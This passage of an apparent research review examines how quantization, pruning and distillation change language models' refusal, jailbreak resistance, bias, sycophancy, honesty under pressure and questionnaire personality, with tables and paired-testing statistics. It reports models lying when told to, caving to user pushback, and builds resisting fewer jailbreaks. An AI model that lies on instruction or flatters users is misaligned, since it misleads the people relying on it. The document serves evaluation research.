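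Better evidence of a rise comes from a second benchmark, CEB, which shares no items with the first. Between the 5.24-bit and 2.79-bit builds, the share of biased continuations rose from 13.5 to 23.0 percent under the independent judge and from 3.5 to 21.9 percent under Qwen3-8B. With about 960 answers per build, even the smaller increase is over five times its standard error if the answers are independent, although Ferrara describes the test as underpowered. The share rose further at one bit under both judges, but that rise may reflect more than rounding because Ferrara describes the one-bit model as a separate backbone.

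With Claude as judge, stereotyping rose under compression in Russian, Japanese and Chinese but stayed flat in English and German. Tech Policy Press' *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* uses the benchmark to argue that regulators who test only in English will miss most of the problem. The prompts differ in content between languages, so stereotyping levels cannot be compared across languages, but this does not affect the trend within each one.

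Letting the model reason before it answered roughly halved the endorsement rate on Qwen, as scored by the Qwen judge. Gemma at 4 bits gave 18 endorsements in 480 answers with or without reasoning. A tester comparing a build with its parent therefore has to use the same reasoning setting and the same judge for both.

### Six dimensions of reliability

von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, compared pruning, quantization and distillation directly, and they did test the parents. They evaluated 17 builds of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics, with tests from a 2024 suite called *TrustLLM*. For each dimension they divided the build's scores by its parent's and averaged the ratios, so that 100 means no change.

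The table shows the raw safety and truthfulness totals, which are two components of the safety score, and the raw sycophancy score, which is one of four parts of truthfulness. Wanda is a pruning method, set here to remove half the weights. SmoothQuant rounds both the weights and the signals passing through the network to 8 bits. The Minitron models and Low-Rank Clone are distilled students, which are cut-down versions of the parent trained with the full parent as their teacher.

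| Build | Harmful requests refused (%) | Jailbreaks resisted (%) | Safety total | Truthfulness total | Sycophancy (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B, parent** | 87.0 | 87.0 | 100 | 100 | 3.7 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 87.1 | 77.9 | 98.0 | 90.9 | 2.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 88.7 | 37.0 | 84.4 | 93.0 | 2.9 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 87.3 | 92.4 | 101.9 | 90.8 | 2.4 |
| Wanda, pruned | 77.9 | 91.0 | 100.7 | 88.7 | 3.1 |
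| Minitron-Depth, distilled | 36.0 | 87.9 | 86.4 | 71.5 | 2.7 |
| Minitron-Width, distilled | 35.6 | 87.9 | 84.2 | 54.3 | 1.4 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B, parent** | 91.0 | 87.0 | 100 | 100 | 4.1 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.4 | 77.9 | 93.1 | 92.8 | 3.4 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 87.9 | 59.5 | 86.8 | 94.4 | 3.4 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 89.6 | 79.5 | 96.3 | 95.0 | 3.0 |
| Wanda, pruned | 85.9 | 35.0 | 76.7 | 93.6 | 3.2 |
| Low-Rank Clone, distilled | 81.2 | 35.0 | 71.9 | 96.2 | 3.3 |

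In the six quantized builds, refusal of plain harmful requests stayed within about three points of the parent. Jailbreak resistance changed much more, most of all in the GPTQ build of Llama, which resisted fewer than half as many jailbreaks as its parent despite refusing slightly more plain requests. The jailbreak scores are the least reliable in the table, though. When von Rad and colleagues checked the classifier that produced them against human labels, it matched on only 8 of 13 jailbreak answers, compared with 13 of 13 for plain harmful requests. Some jailbreak scores are also identical, which is odd for a test of 1,300 prompts. Three Qwen builds made by different methods all scored 35.00, and both AWQ builds scored 77.85.

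A model's total safety score can stay high even when it refuses far fewer harmful requests. The two distilled Minitron models refused about 36 percent of harmful requests, compared with 87 percent for their parent, yet their totals are 86.4 and 84.2. Each total is an average that also includes jailbreak resistance, which barely changed, and a score for handling safe requests, which improved. Von Rad and colleagues call Llama's safety notably robust to compression based on these totals, but the distilled models' refusal rates do not support that description. Refusals may have fallen because the training text contained few for the distilled models to copy.

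### The sycophancy score

Sycophancy means telling users what they seem to want to hear. In the main *TrustLLM* test for it, the user reveals a preference and then asks a question on which it might bias the answer. For example, a self-described technophile asks whether everyone should cut their screen time. The test has a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic sample answer to each question, and it scores the model's response *r* by its similarity to each:

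score = cos(*r*, non-sycophantic answer) − cos(*r*, sycophantic answer)

The 16 models in the original study had average scores between 0.019 and 0.043. The UniComp figures match this scale if divided by 100, and higher scores are also better under its formula.

All 17 builds scored worse than their parents on sycophancy, the part of the truthfulness score concerned with pleasing the user. In the six quantized builds, where plain refusal hardly changed, the sycophancy score dropped by 17 to 35 percent, which accounts for more than half of the lost truthfulness in each. Without sycophancy, their truthfulness totals rise from 91–95 to 96–102, where the parent's total is 100. The quantized models were therefore about as good as their parents at answering factual questions and spotting false statements, and only their sycophancy scores fell consistently.

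The sycophancy measure is too weak to make this a clear case of a disposition changing while refusal stayed steady. A response that is equally close to both sample answers scores zero, so a lower score can mean more flattery or just a vaguer answer. Minitron-Width has the lowest score, but it also lost nearly half its truthfulness overall, which suggests general damage more than sycophancy. The comparison also uses only two parent scores. If Llama's 3.7 was high by chance, all nine of its builds would appear to have become more sycophantic. Von Rad and colleagues report no margins of error for these scores.

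### Whether refusal predicts the rest

von Rad and colleagues compared each dimension with how well the builds had kept their general abilities. Truthfulness, robustness and ethics followed ability closely, with rank correlations between 0.73 and 0.90. Safety did not follow it at all (−0.04), and the correlations for fairness and privacy were too weak to be significant.

Their tables also allow a comparison between refusal and truthfulness, which they do not report. Across the 17 builds, the safety and truthfulness totals have a rank correlation of −0.32, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample this small. Plain refusal has a correlation of 0.57 with truthfulness when both are taken relative to the parent, but this depends on four Llama builds, two pruned and two distilled, that come last on both measures. Without them the correlation is 0.04. Refusal was therefore a sign of severe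 damage, but it did not predict truthfulness among the other builds.

The fairness totals, which range from 58 to 124, are harder to use. Much of the variation comes from one component, based on salary predictions for people of different sex and race. The table marks lower values of this component as better, but higher values raise the totals. The stereotype component changed by less than two points under quantization in all six builds. That test consists mostly of prompts to recognise or agree with a stereotype, so the result is compatible with Ferrara's finding that scores on such short-form checks barely change.

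One further experiment bears on Ferrara's explanation of why compression would spare refusal and harm other behaviour. Ferrara's argument about margins leads to a minimum number of bits, *b*, for keeping the risk of a flip below a chosen level:

*b* ≥ ½ log₂(κ*z*²/*m*²)

Here *m* is the margin by which the model's current choice leads the alternatives, κ reflects how strongly rounding disturbs that margin, and *z* is larger for a stricter risk limit. Halving the margin raises the minimum precision by one bit, so no single precision is right for every behaviour. Ferrara adds that quantization methods typically use code and chat as sample text. If that text never triggers a behaviour, it provides no signal for protecting the weights behind it.

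von Rad and colleagues changed the sample text to mathematics and science problems. A pruned Llama's score on school arithmetic rose from 36.9 to 55 percent, as the argument would predict. In quantized models, the same change brought no significant improvement. The choice of sample text may therefore matter a good deal for pruning and much less for quantization, which is the case that Ferrara's argument was meant to explain.

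### The same bias by different measures

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, compared four models with 28 quantized builds on 13 benchmarks. The direction of the change in bias depended on whether they scored the models' answers or the probabilities behind them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the bias score on ambiguous BBQ questions rose from 3.8 to 7.0 with 4-bit AWQ and to 13.0 with 3-bit AWQ. The 4-bit build's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 63.1 to 64.8.

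A different test compares the probabilities a model assigns to stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. The 3-bit build scored as less biased than its parent on this test. Its preference for the stereotypical sentence was 66.7 percent, compared with 73.4 percent for the parent, where 50 is neutral. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that quantization had made both kinds of sentence less probable, and they conclude that the models had become less certain rather than less prejudiced.

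Toxicity usually fell, as it had in the 2024 study. In Qwen2.5-14B, 4-bit GPTQ cut the share of toxic continuations from 56.5 to 25.6 percent. But the prompts asked for toxic text, so a model that follows instructions less well will also tend to score as less toxic. Marcuzzi and colleagues ruled out shorter answers as the main cause, but found that quantized models gave fewer useful answers.

Other results show that a single comparison can be erratic. A measure of unequal treatment of men and women in Llama, based on 200 prompts, fell from 6.1 to 0.2 with 4-bit GPTQ but rose to 13.8 with 8-bit GPTQ, although the 8-bit build is much closer to the parent model. 4-bit AWQ had no significant effect on Qwen's BBQ results. Aggregate scores can also hide opposite shifts for different groups. Xu, Gupta and colleagues found that 8-bit rounding of Llama-2-13B raised the BBQ bias score for age by 9.4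 points and lowered the score for race combined with gender by 1.2 points. Later studies found that individual answers flip within such benchmarks.

Marcuzzi and colleagues removed refusals before they scored the answers, so their study cannot show whether refusal held steady in the models that became more biased. *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* (2025) suggests that refusal may not always hold steady. Its 3-bit and 4-bit models often kept their accuracy on general tasks but had high refusal rates and sudden failures on some trustworthiness tests.

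### From bias to honesty

Only two of these studies report plain refusal alongside other behaviour for the same builds. In both, quantization changed refusal little, by at most about one point in Ferrara's Qwen builds and about three in the UniComp builds. At least one other measure changed in each of the six quantized UniComp builds. Whether other behaviour changed in Ferrara's Qwen models depends on the benchmark and the judge. By contrast, all 11 pruned or distilled UniComp builds refused fewer harmful requests than their parents, by 5 to 51 points, so counting refusals would at least have revealed a problem.

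The other measures moved in different directions. Under quantization, stereotyping in generated answers tended to increase and toxicity tended to decrease. The sycophancy score got worse, while the ethics score stayed within about four percent of the parent model's. A tester who finds more bias in a build therefore cannot infer that it is also less honest.

Bias results are still relevant to other dispositions because volunteering a stereotype is a propensity, something the model does unprompted when it could do otherwise. CEB gives reasonable evidence that such a propensity can increase under quantization while refusal stays flat, which is enough to reject the general assumption that steady refusal means steady behaviour. Whether the same happens to honesty depends on how wide a margin training has left between honest and dishonest answers. Developers train models directly to answer truthfully,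 which may be why the factual parts of the UniComp truthfulness score held up so well under quantization. Resisting a user's mistaken opinion could have a narrower margin, and the sycophancy scores are weak evidence of this. None of these studies tests whether a model accepts correction or shutdown.

There is even less evidence on merging. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) studied methods for shortening a model's reasoning, some of which work by merging. Among eight-billion-parameter models, safety varied substantially with the merging strategy, and most of the methods studied worsened at least one aspect of trustworthiness. But these merges were meant to change how the model reasons, so their effects may not carry over to merges made for other purposes.

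## Honesty, sycophancy and personality in compressed models

A model is *truthful* when its statements are true, and *honest* when they match its beliefs. A model that believes a common myth and repeats it is honest but not truthful. Here, a model's "belief" means the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt favours a particular answer.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, argue that many tests of honesty really measure accuracy, or whether the model's beliefs are correct. MASK first elicits the model's belief about a fact, then pressures the model to say something else. For example, a tester might ask whether a product is safe, then ask again after telling the model to act as the manufacturer's press officer. A statement that contradicts the elicited belief counts as a lie, whether or not the belief was correct.

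The benchmark has over 1,500 examples, and *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists its six kinds of pressure. Some prompts call for inventing statistics or continuing a draft that already contains falsehoods. Others test whether the model stands by a false statement it made earlier. One group supplies the facts in the prompt, so no separate question about the model's beliefs is needed.

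Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Most leading models scored well on truthfulness benchmarks but showed a substantial tendency to lie under pressure. A good truthfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a compressed model is honest.

A bad score is ambiguous too. Let *k* be the share of true-or-false questions on which the model's belief is correct, and *h* the chance that it states its belief. If *h* is the same for correct and mistaken beliefs, the share of true statements is

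*T* = *kh* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *h*)

With *k* = 0.90 and *h* = 0.95, *T* is 86 percent. Suppose compression lowers *T* to 77 percent. Either *k* has fallen to 0.80, which means the model knows less, or *h* has fallen to about 0.84, which means it is less honest. A truthfulness test measures only *T*, so its score doesn't show which of the two changed.

### Lost knowledge on TruthfulQA

In *ACE-Compression*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran both TruthfulQA and C-Eval, a knowledge test made up of Chinese exam questions, on the same versions of each model. They compressed six models with up to three 4-bit methods and two kinds of pruning, each of which removed half the weights in the main layers. Unstructured pruning can remove weights anywhere in those layers, while 2:4 pruning must remove two out of every four consecutive weights. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three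 of the models. TruthfulQA counts an answer as correct when the model rates the best answer most probable.

| Model | Test | Parent | AWQ, 4-bit | Unstructured pruning | 2:4 pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 40.4 | 37.9 | 31.8 | 28.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | C-Eval | 53.2 | 51.6 | 38.3 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | TruthfulQA | 55.3 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | C-Eval | 83.0 | 81.8 | 70.0 | 50.6 |
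| Llama-70B | TruthfulQA | 50.1 | 46.3 | 41.7 | 35.0 |
| Llama-70B | C-Eval | 67.5 | 66.6 | 58.3 | 44.9 |

Both scores fell in all 12 pruned builds, and in each of the six models 2:4 pruning lowered both more than unstructured pruning did. One would expect this if the pruned models had mainly lost knowledge, although pruning could damage knowledge and honesty together. The pruned Tülu models' low TruthfulQA scores are ambiguous in the same way and do not show that these models had become less honest.

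The AWQ build of Llama-70B fits this explanation less well, because it lost 3.8 points on TruthfulQA but only 0.9 on C-Eval. However, each TruthfulQA score has a standard error of about 1.75 points, so one such case among 17 quantized builds could easily be due to chance.

Even the direction of a change can depend on the scoring. Ning and colleagues had the pruned models write their own answers and compared these with reference answers. The 2:4 build of Llama-3.1-8B improved on this measure, from −0.60 to −0.18, while its multiple-choice score fell by 12 points. They warn against reading the improvement as greater truthfulness, since the pruned model may write in a style that the metric favours.

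### Telling a quantized model to lie

Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, come closer to separating knowledge from honesty. They tested eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, along with 4-bit versions made with AWQ and GPTQ and 2-bit versions made with the newer AQLM methods. For most of these models, the main task was to judge whether simple statements were true or false, such as a statement that a named city is in a named country. Other statements were negated or joined in pairs with "and" or "or".

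Across 11 builds, rounding to 4 bits lowered accuracy by no more than 2.2 points on plain affirmative statements and 2.9 on plain negated ones. On statements joined by "and", accuracy fell from 91.8 to 73.7 percent in the AWQ build of Qwen2.5-14B, but the GPTQ build of the same model scored 93.4.

Model size mattered more at 2 bits. Llama-3.1-70B lost less than a percentage point of accuracy on affirmative statements, while one 2-bit build of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 97.2 to 68.5 percent. That build fell to 49.4 percent on negated statements, no better than guessing.

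On TruthfulQA, 60.1 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's written answers were truthful at 16 bits, compared with 59.6 and 59.2 percent at 4 bits. With 817 questions, sampling error could account for differences of this size. Llama-2-13B fell slightly more, from 67.8 percent to between 64 and 65 percent. A model's score can also change because it avoids questions more or less often, since "I have no comment" counts as a truthful answer.

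Fu and colleagues then placed an instruction before each true-or-false item. The "honest" instruction told the model that it always tells the truth, the "neutral" one told it to judge correctness, and the "deceptive" one told it that it always lies. GPT-4o wrote five variants of each, bringing the total to 18 prompts. Accuracy stayed high and fairly steady under the honest and neutral prompts, but the deceptive prompts often made the models give false answers.

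Fu and colleagues report that deceptive prompts subverted the models at full precision, 4 bits and 2 bits alike. They chart the results without testing whether the quantized models yielded more than the full-precision originals, and they leave the effect of quantization on this susceptibility to future work. The experiment therefore shows that these models can follow an instruction to lie, but it doesn't support the abstract's presentation of this as a vulnerability of quantized models or the conclusion's claim that quantization introduces it.

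Accuracy under such an instruction is also hard to interpret as honesty. A model that obeyed perfectly would score close to zero, and one too damaged to understand the task would score about 50 percent. A compressed model that seems to resist the deceptive prompt better than its parent might therefore only be worse at following instructions. MASK's situations are less direct, so they are more like the pressures a deployed model would face.

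### The truth inside the network

To find out whether the models still represented the truth while giving false answers, Fu and colleagues used *probes*, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activations. They took the activations at each layer just before the model answered and trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones. They trained it on all topics except one, such as the locations of cities, and tested it on the omitted topic.

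For both Llama-3.1-8B and its AWQ build, probe accuracy rose through the lower layers and levelled off near 100 percent in the upper ones, under the deceptive prompts as well as the honest one. The probe serves a similar purpose to MASK's neutral question, and its accuracy suggests that a false answer under a deceptive prompt does not come from lost knowledge.

A successful probe shows only that the information is present in a form that a simple classifier can read. The model may not use it when it answers. The statements were also easy, and because both versions scored near the maximum, the probe could not have revealed a small difference. In a second analysis, the original models separated true from false statements more strongly than the quantized ones, so quantization may have weakened the representation slightly.

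### When the user pushes back

In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) audited SycEval, a benchmark that responds to a model's answer with a scripted objection and counts how often the model abandons the answer. They ran part of the audit on Qwen3-4B at 4 bits and at full precision. The two versions gave the same initial answer to 39 of 40 sampled questions. Moving an instruction about answer format from the objection to the original question reduced the rate of abandoned answers by 7.8 points at 4 bits and 11.1 points at full precision.

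The comparison was meant to test whether quantization caused the formatting effect, and it rules that out. It does not show which version caves more, because two models can respond similarly to a template change and still cave at different rates.

None of the compression studies covered so far runs MASK on both a parent model and its compressed build, or reports how often each gives up a correct answer under pushback. The UniComp sycophancy scores come closest, but they measure similarity to sample answers. There is still too little evidence to say whether quantization or pruning makes models more sycophantic. Distillation raises a further problem because a student model may pick up sycophancy from its teacher's outputs.

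The audit shows that a prompt's wording and layout could distort a comparison between parent and build. Models adopted the user's answer 14 to 50 points more often when the objection named a specific alternative answer. Moving the format instruction raised the rate of caving in one model and lowered it in another on the same questions. A tester therefore has to use the same template for parent and build, and preferably repeat the comparison with other templates.

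Sycophancy results also depend on which questions are scored and how many replies are sampled. A compressed model that knows less will start with more wrong answers, and giving up a wrong answer after an objection may be an improvement. Scoring only the questions that both versions first answered correctly avoids this problem. Gupta and colleagues did this when they compared two different models. They also drew 20 replies per question, because a model that gives up a correct answer in 20 percent of samples may never do so under greedy decoding.

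Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, offer a test that someone could apply to builds. They presented the same situations in eight versions, in which the user sounded confident, distressed or eager for approval, for example, or asked for an independent judgement. Requests for reassurance and signs of distress often made models more sycophantic. Their sensitivity score is the share of pairs of versions on which the model's behaviour differs. If it is sycophantic in *s* of the eight versions, the score for that situation is

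*s*(8 − *s*)/28

A model that is sycophantic on four of the eight versions scores 0.57, but one that is sycophantic on all eight scores zero, so the overall rate of sycophancy has to be reported alongside the score. Huang and colleagues compared nine different models, not several builds of one model. It would be worth comparing compressed builds with their parent too, because a build could match its parent on the neutral version and still be more sycophantic toward a distressed user.

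### Personality types at 4 and 2 bits

Personality questionnaires are broader than a test of one behaviour, and researchers have given them to parents and builds. In *When Personality Meets Quantization*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) used the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), which sorts people into 16 types by four either-or letters. The model rated its agreement with 60 statements on a seven-point scale, and the researchers recorded its most probable rating for each statement.

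Among six models, the 4-bit builds kept the parent's MBTI type in 9 of 12 cases and the 2-bit builds in 4 of 6. The only letter that changed was the one for "thinking" or "feeling". The most common type was ENFJ, which MBTI associates with warmth and guidance, and Fu and colleagues suggest that it reflects the helpful assistant that developers train models to be. All six 2-bit builds tested as ENFJ. This uniformity might mean that personality survived compression, but a shared habit in answering rating scales could also produce it.

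They also told each model to adopt each of the 16 types. For Llama-3.1-8B the results were:

| Version | Matched the requested type | Gave the same type as the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Parent, 16-bit | 7 of 16 | n/a |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 9 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 8 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| AQLM-PV, 2-bit | 5 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

The 2-bit build was the least consistent, but it differed from the 4-bit builds by only two cases. The parent followed fewer than half of the requests. By contrast, models with 70 billion parameters or more stayed ENFJ at full precision whatever type the prompt requested, and quantization made them more likely to follow the request. A tester who checked only the default type would miss that change.

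### Role play and self-description

One of ACE-Compression's two measures of personality is a role-play test, in which the model plays a character in conversation and a scoring model rates the result. Quantized models generally scored close to their parent models. Pruned models kept 81 to 88 percent of the parent's score on measures of knowledge about the character, but only 75 percent for behaving in character and 74 percent for varied expression.

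Playing a role on request is mainly an ability, so a lower role-play score is weak evidence of how the model behaves outside a role. The averages also obscure an unusual result for the AWQ build of Qwen2.5-32B, which matched its parent on character consistency but fell from 3.22 to 2.77 on attractiveness as a role-player.

The other measure is a set of psychological questionnaires. A 4-bit build of Llama-70B scored 7.4 for manipulativeness, compared with 2.0 for its parent, and 7.5 for psychopathy, compared with 2.8. Ning and colleagues say that compression tends to move models towards such traits, but the pattern is uneven. Three builds of DeepSeek-V2-Lite scored no higher than their parent for manipulativeness. The GPTQ build of Llama-70B averaged 4.5 on that scale, but its answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.8.

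Some drift is likely even under a harmless change. In Kaya's tests, 8-bit builds predicted reference text almost exactly as well as their parents, yet they reproduced only 7 to 35 percent of the parents' forced-start replies token for token. An 8-bit build can therefore serve as a baseline for drift. Ning and colleagues include one, for Llama-70B, on a questionnaire that places the model on five personality axes from 0 to 100:

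| Build of Llama-70B | Average shift from the parent (points) |
|---|---|
| GPTQ, 8-bit | 5.5 |
| Three 4-bit builds | 16.6 to 21.8 |
| Two pruned builds | 40.1 and 44.5 |

The 4-bit builds' answers shifted three to four times as far as the 8-bit build's. But the AWQ build received the same personality type as the parent in all 20 runs, and the GPTQ build did in 19. The type can therefore stay the same even when the answers shift considerably. Across all six models, the average shift was about 10 points at 4 bits and 17 after pruning.

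### Whether questionnaire answers predict behaviour

These shifts matter for safety only if a model's self-description helps predict what it will do, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does. Questionnaire results can differ between studies even for the same parent model. The MBTI study classified the original Llama-3.1-8B as ENFJ, but in ACE-Compression its 20 runs split evenly between ESFP and ISFP. For five of the six parents in ACE-Compression, the runs split evenly between two types, so there was no single type for compression to preserve. Llama-70B, however, was ENFJ in both studies.

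The type can also change without any change to the weights. When Fu and colleagues gave an earlier layer more influence over the final answer, the full-precision Llama-3.1-8B moved through several types. They advise against treating the labels as fixed identities.

The Llama-70B build with high manipulativeness on the questionnaire got 81.9 on a test of emotional understanding, against 82.3 for its parent, and its TruthfulQA score fell by less than two points. Neither test gives a model an opportunity to manipulate anyone, so they could not have detected manipulativeness even if it were real.

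Running questionnaires and behavioural tests on the same builds would help show whether questionnaire answers track behaviour. If builds that describe themselves as more manipulative also lie more often under pressure in MASK, a questionnaire could serve as a quick screen. Until someone shows this, a large shift in personality scores is a reason to run a behavioural test, but a stable score is not evidence that honesty has survived compression. Neither ACE-Compression nor the two studies led by Yao Fu measured refusal, so they also cannot show whether a refusal test would have detected any of these changes.

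## Changes hidden behind an unchanged average score

Most of the comparisons so far use the average scores of a parent model and its build. These averages can hide flips in individual answers that cancel out. Finding those flips requires a paired comparison, in which the tester gives both models the same items and compares their answers one by one.

### Counting flips in each direction

Suppose a parent and its build each answer 1,000 questions, and every answer is either acceptable or unacceptable. The results might look like this:

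| | Build acceptable | Build unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Parent acceptable** | 730 | 70 |
| **Parent unacceptable** | 70 | 130 |

Both models give 800 acceptable answers, so the net change is zero. But the build has flipped on 140 questions, or 14 percent.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced a measure for compressed language models that counts flips, or answers that change from correct to incorrect or back. Under six quantization schemes, accuracy changed by no more than two points, yet up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped. Only 8-bit GPTQ flipped almost no answers. These counts exclude changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised them by 20 to 40 percent on multiple-choice tests.

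The balance between right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right flips is surprising, because a wrong answer to a four-option question can change to three other options, only one of which is right. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the margin between the probabilities of a model's top two options. This margin tends to be smaller when the model is wrong, so wrong answers change more often. In a 4-bit build of Llama-2-70B, 13.2 percent of the parent's wrong answers on MMLU changed, compared with 5.0 percent of its right ones. Wrong answers that change also become right more than a third of the time, because the remaining options are not equally likely.

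The flips coincided with some loss of quality in longer answers. When GPT-4 judged conversations, it gave the 16-bit Llama-2-70B a score of 7.43 out of 10 and its six compressed versions scores between 6.80 and 7.23. Smaller models' scores sometimes rose after compression. Dutta and colleagues treat flips only as a warning that behaviour has changed, since the change may never matter to a user.

### Flips without any compression

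Some answers flip even when the weights stay the same. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on about 25,000 benchmark items, then repeated the same command. On the second run, 1.3 percent of the scores flipped. When they changed the serving program, the type of GPU or the number of GPUs, 2.4 to 2.8 percent flipped. Adding numbers in a different order slightly changes how a computer rounds them, which is enough to change an answer when the model's top choices are nearly tied. A tester therefore has to run the parent twice to know how many flips to expect when the weights haven't changed.

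To separate a real decline from noise, Kübler and colleagues use McNemar's test, which ignores the items on which the models agree and checks whether the flips split evenly between improvements and declines. If the build is neither better nor worse on average, each flip is equally likely to go either way. With 140 flips, the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of √140, or about 12. A split of 76 to 64 could therefore easily arise by chance, while one at least as uneven as 85 to 55 would do so less than 2 percent of the time.

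Pairing also makes a net change easier to detect with the same data. In the example above, the paired standard error of the net change is 1.2 points. A tester who treated the two sets of answers as separate samples would calculate 1.8 points and could miss a real decline.

Four of the Llama-3.1-8B results show why the number of flips is not enough:

| Version compared with the first run | Scores flipped (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
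|---|---|---|
| Same model, second run | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Weights and signals at 8 bits (FP8) | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| KV cache at 8 bits (FP8) | 9.0 | −0.8 |
| Weights at 4 bits | 12.6 | −1.7 |

The two 8-bit versions flipped almost equally often, but only the one with the compressed cache had a significant loss. A rule that rejected any version with more than 5 percent flips would have treated them alike.

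Whether a test detects a decline also depends on how it combines benchmarks. Pooling every item works best when a decline affects all of them. An alternative is to find the largest standardised fall on any single benchmark and correct for having checked several. In another 8-bit build of the same model, the pooled test found no significant decline (*p* = 0.21), but the single-benchmark test did (*p* = 0.014). A change in one disposition would be this kind of decline, limited to one part of a broad safety suite.

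### Bias flips in 50 quantized models

*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) applies paired comparison to 50 quantized builds of ten models with up to 14 billion parameters. It uses 13 bias datasets, nine with fixed answer options and four with open-ended answers. In most cases the overall bias score did not change significantly. Even in those cases, 13 to 14 percent of answers flipped on two multiple-choice datasets, including BBQ, and 21 percent flipped on a dataset of multi-turn conversations.

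The 21 percent figure depends on a judge model, Llama Guard 3, whose labels were not checked by a human on the conversation dataset. On the datasets that were checked, the annotator confirmed 64 percent of the changes Llama Guard reported, but also found changes in 12 percent of the pairs Llama Guard labelled unchanged. The first kind of error raises the measured flip rate and the second lowers it, so the true rate could be lower or higher. The multiple-choice results are safer to rely on because they do not need a judge.

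Answers on which the parent was uncertain were 3 to 11 times more likely to flip than confident ones. Hua and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty causes flips by training Qwen2.5-0.5B to be less certain on BBQ questions and then rounding its weights to 4 bits. More of its answers flipped. This directly supports Ferrara's argument about margins, though the evidence comes from one very small model.

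Xu, Gupta and colleagues had found opposite shifts for different groups at 8 bits, and such shifts appeared here too. Across the quantized builds of Qwen2.5-14B, biased answers on BBQ fell by 10.3 points for questions about short people and rose by 7 points for questions about men. Averaged over all ten models, the same shifts were only −1.1 and +1.6 points. The most extreme single builds showed a fall of 14.1 points and a rise of 18.6, but these came from two different models, although the paper's introduction suggests they came from one. Picking the largest of many measured shifts also exaggerates their size. The average score on an honesty test could hide opposite shifts in the same way, for example if a build became more truthful about history and less truthful about medicine.

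### New stereotypes where the parent had none

Flips in both directions leave open whether compression tends to make a behaviour worse. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, looked at one direction. They asked three models 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions, five times each, and picked out the questions on which the 16-bit parent had never given the stereotypical answer. They then counted how many of these drew at least one such answer from each build:

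| Model | 8 bits (%) | 4 bits (%) | 3 bits (%) | Rise in perplexity at 4 bits (%) | Rise in perplexity at 3 bits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 27.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9 | 5.6 | 17.7 | 2.8 | 10.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5 | 3.4 | 21.1 | 10.5 | 83.3 |

Rath and Maliakkal did not run the parent models a second time, so some of these questions may have drawn a stereotype by chance. The low figures at 8 bits suggest that chance explains little of the result at 3 bits. However, the count covers only questions where the parent gave no stereotypes, so it can't show decreases. On questions where the parent almost always gave the stereotype, the 3-bit models gave it less often.

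At 3 bits, the net effect was still a rise, from 17.5 to 24.2 percent of all answers. The average bias score would have shown this, and the jump in perplexity would have been a warning sign in at least two of the models. At 4 bits, the changes were smaller and easier to miss.

Pruning produced a clearer case of a hidden change. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) used the Wanda method to remove half the weights from three models. In Phi-3.5-mini, the share of stereotypical answers fell slightly, from 14.9 to 14.4 percent, but the pruned model gave stereotypical answers to 7.9 percent of the questions that the parent had never answered with a stereotype. In Mistral-7B, the share of stereotypical answers rose from 28.2 to 51.9 percent while perplexity rose by only 3.5 percent, so a developer who checked only perplexity would have missed the increase in bias.

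These results count against saving money on paired tests by dropping items whose score never changes when the parent answers them repeatedly. Kübler and colleagues recommend this because such items rarely flip. On a large knowledge test, it removed almost half the items and kept 2,116 of the 2,472 flips in a 4-bit build. But the parent had been consistent on the questions in the table above. A tester who dropped the items a parent always handles well would lose many of the items on which a new bad behavior could first appear.

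### KL divergence and total variation

Instead of comparing final answers, a tester can compare the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Let *p* be the parent's probabilities, *q* the build's, *T* the number of positions in a text and *v* any token in the vocabulary. Two measures of distance are in common use:

KL divergence = (1/*T*) Σₜ Σᵥ *p*ₜ(*v*) · log(*p*ₜ(*v*)/*q*ₜ(*v*))

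Total variation = (1/*T*) Σₜ ½ Σᵥ |*p*ₜ(*v*) − *q*ₜ(*v*)|

Total variation and KL divergence are both zero when the two models assign the same probability to every token. Total variation is the share of probability that has moved from some tokens to others, so it never exceeds 1. KL divergence depends on the ratios between the two models' probabilities and has no upper limit.

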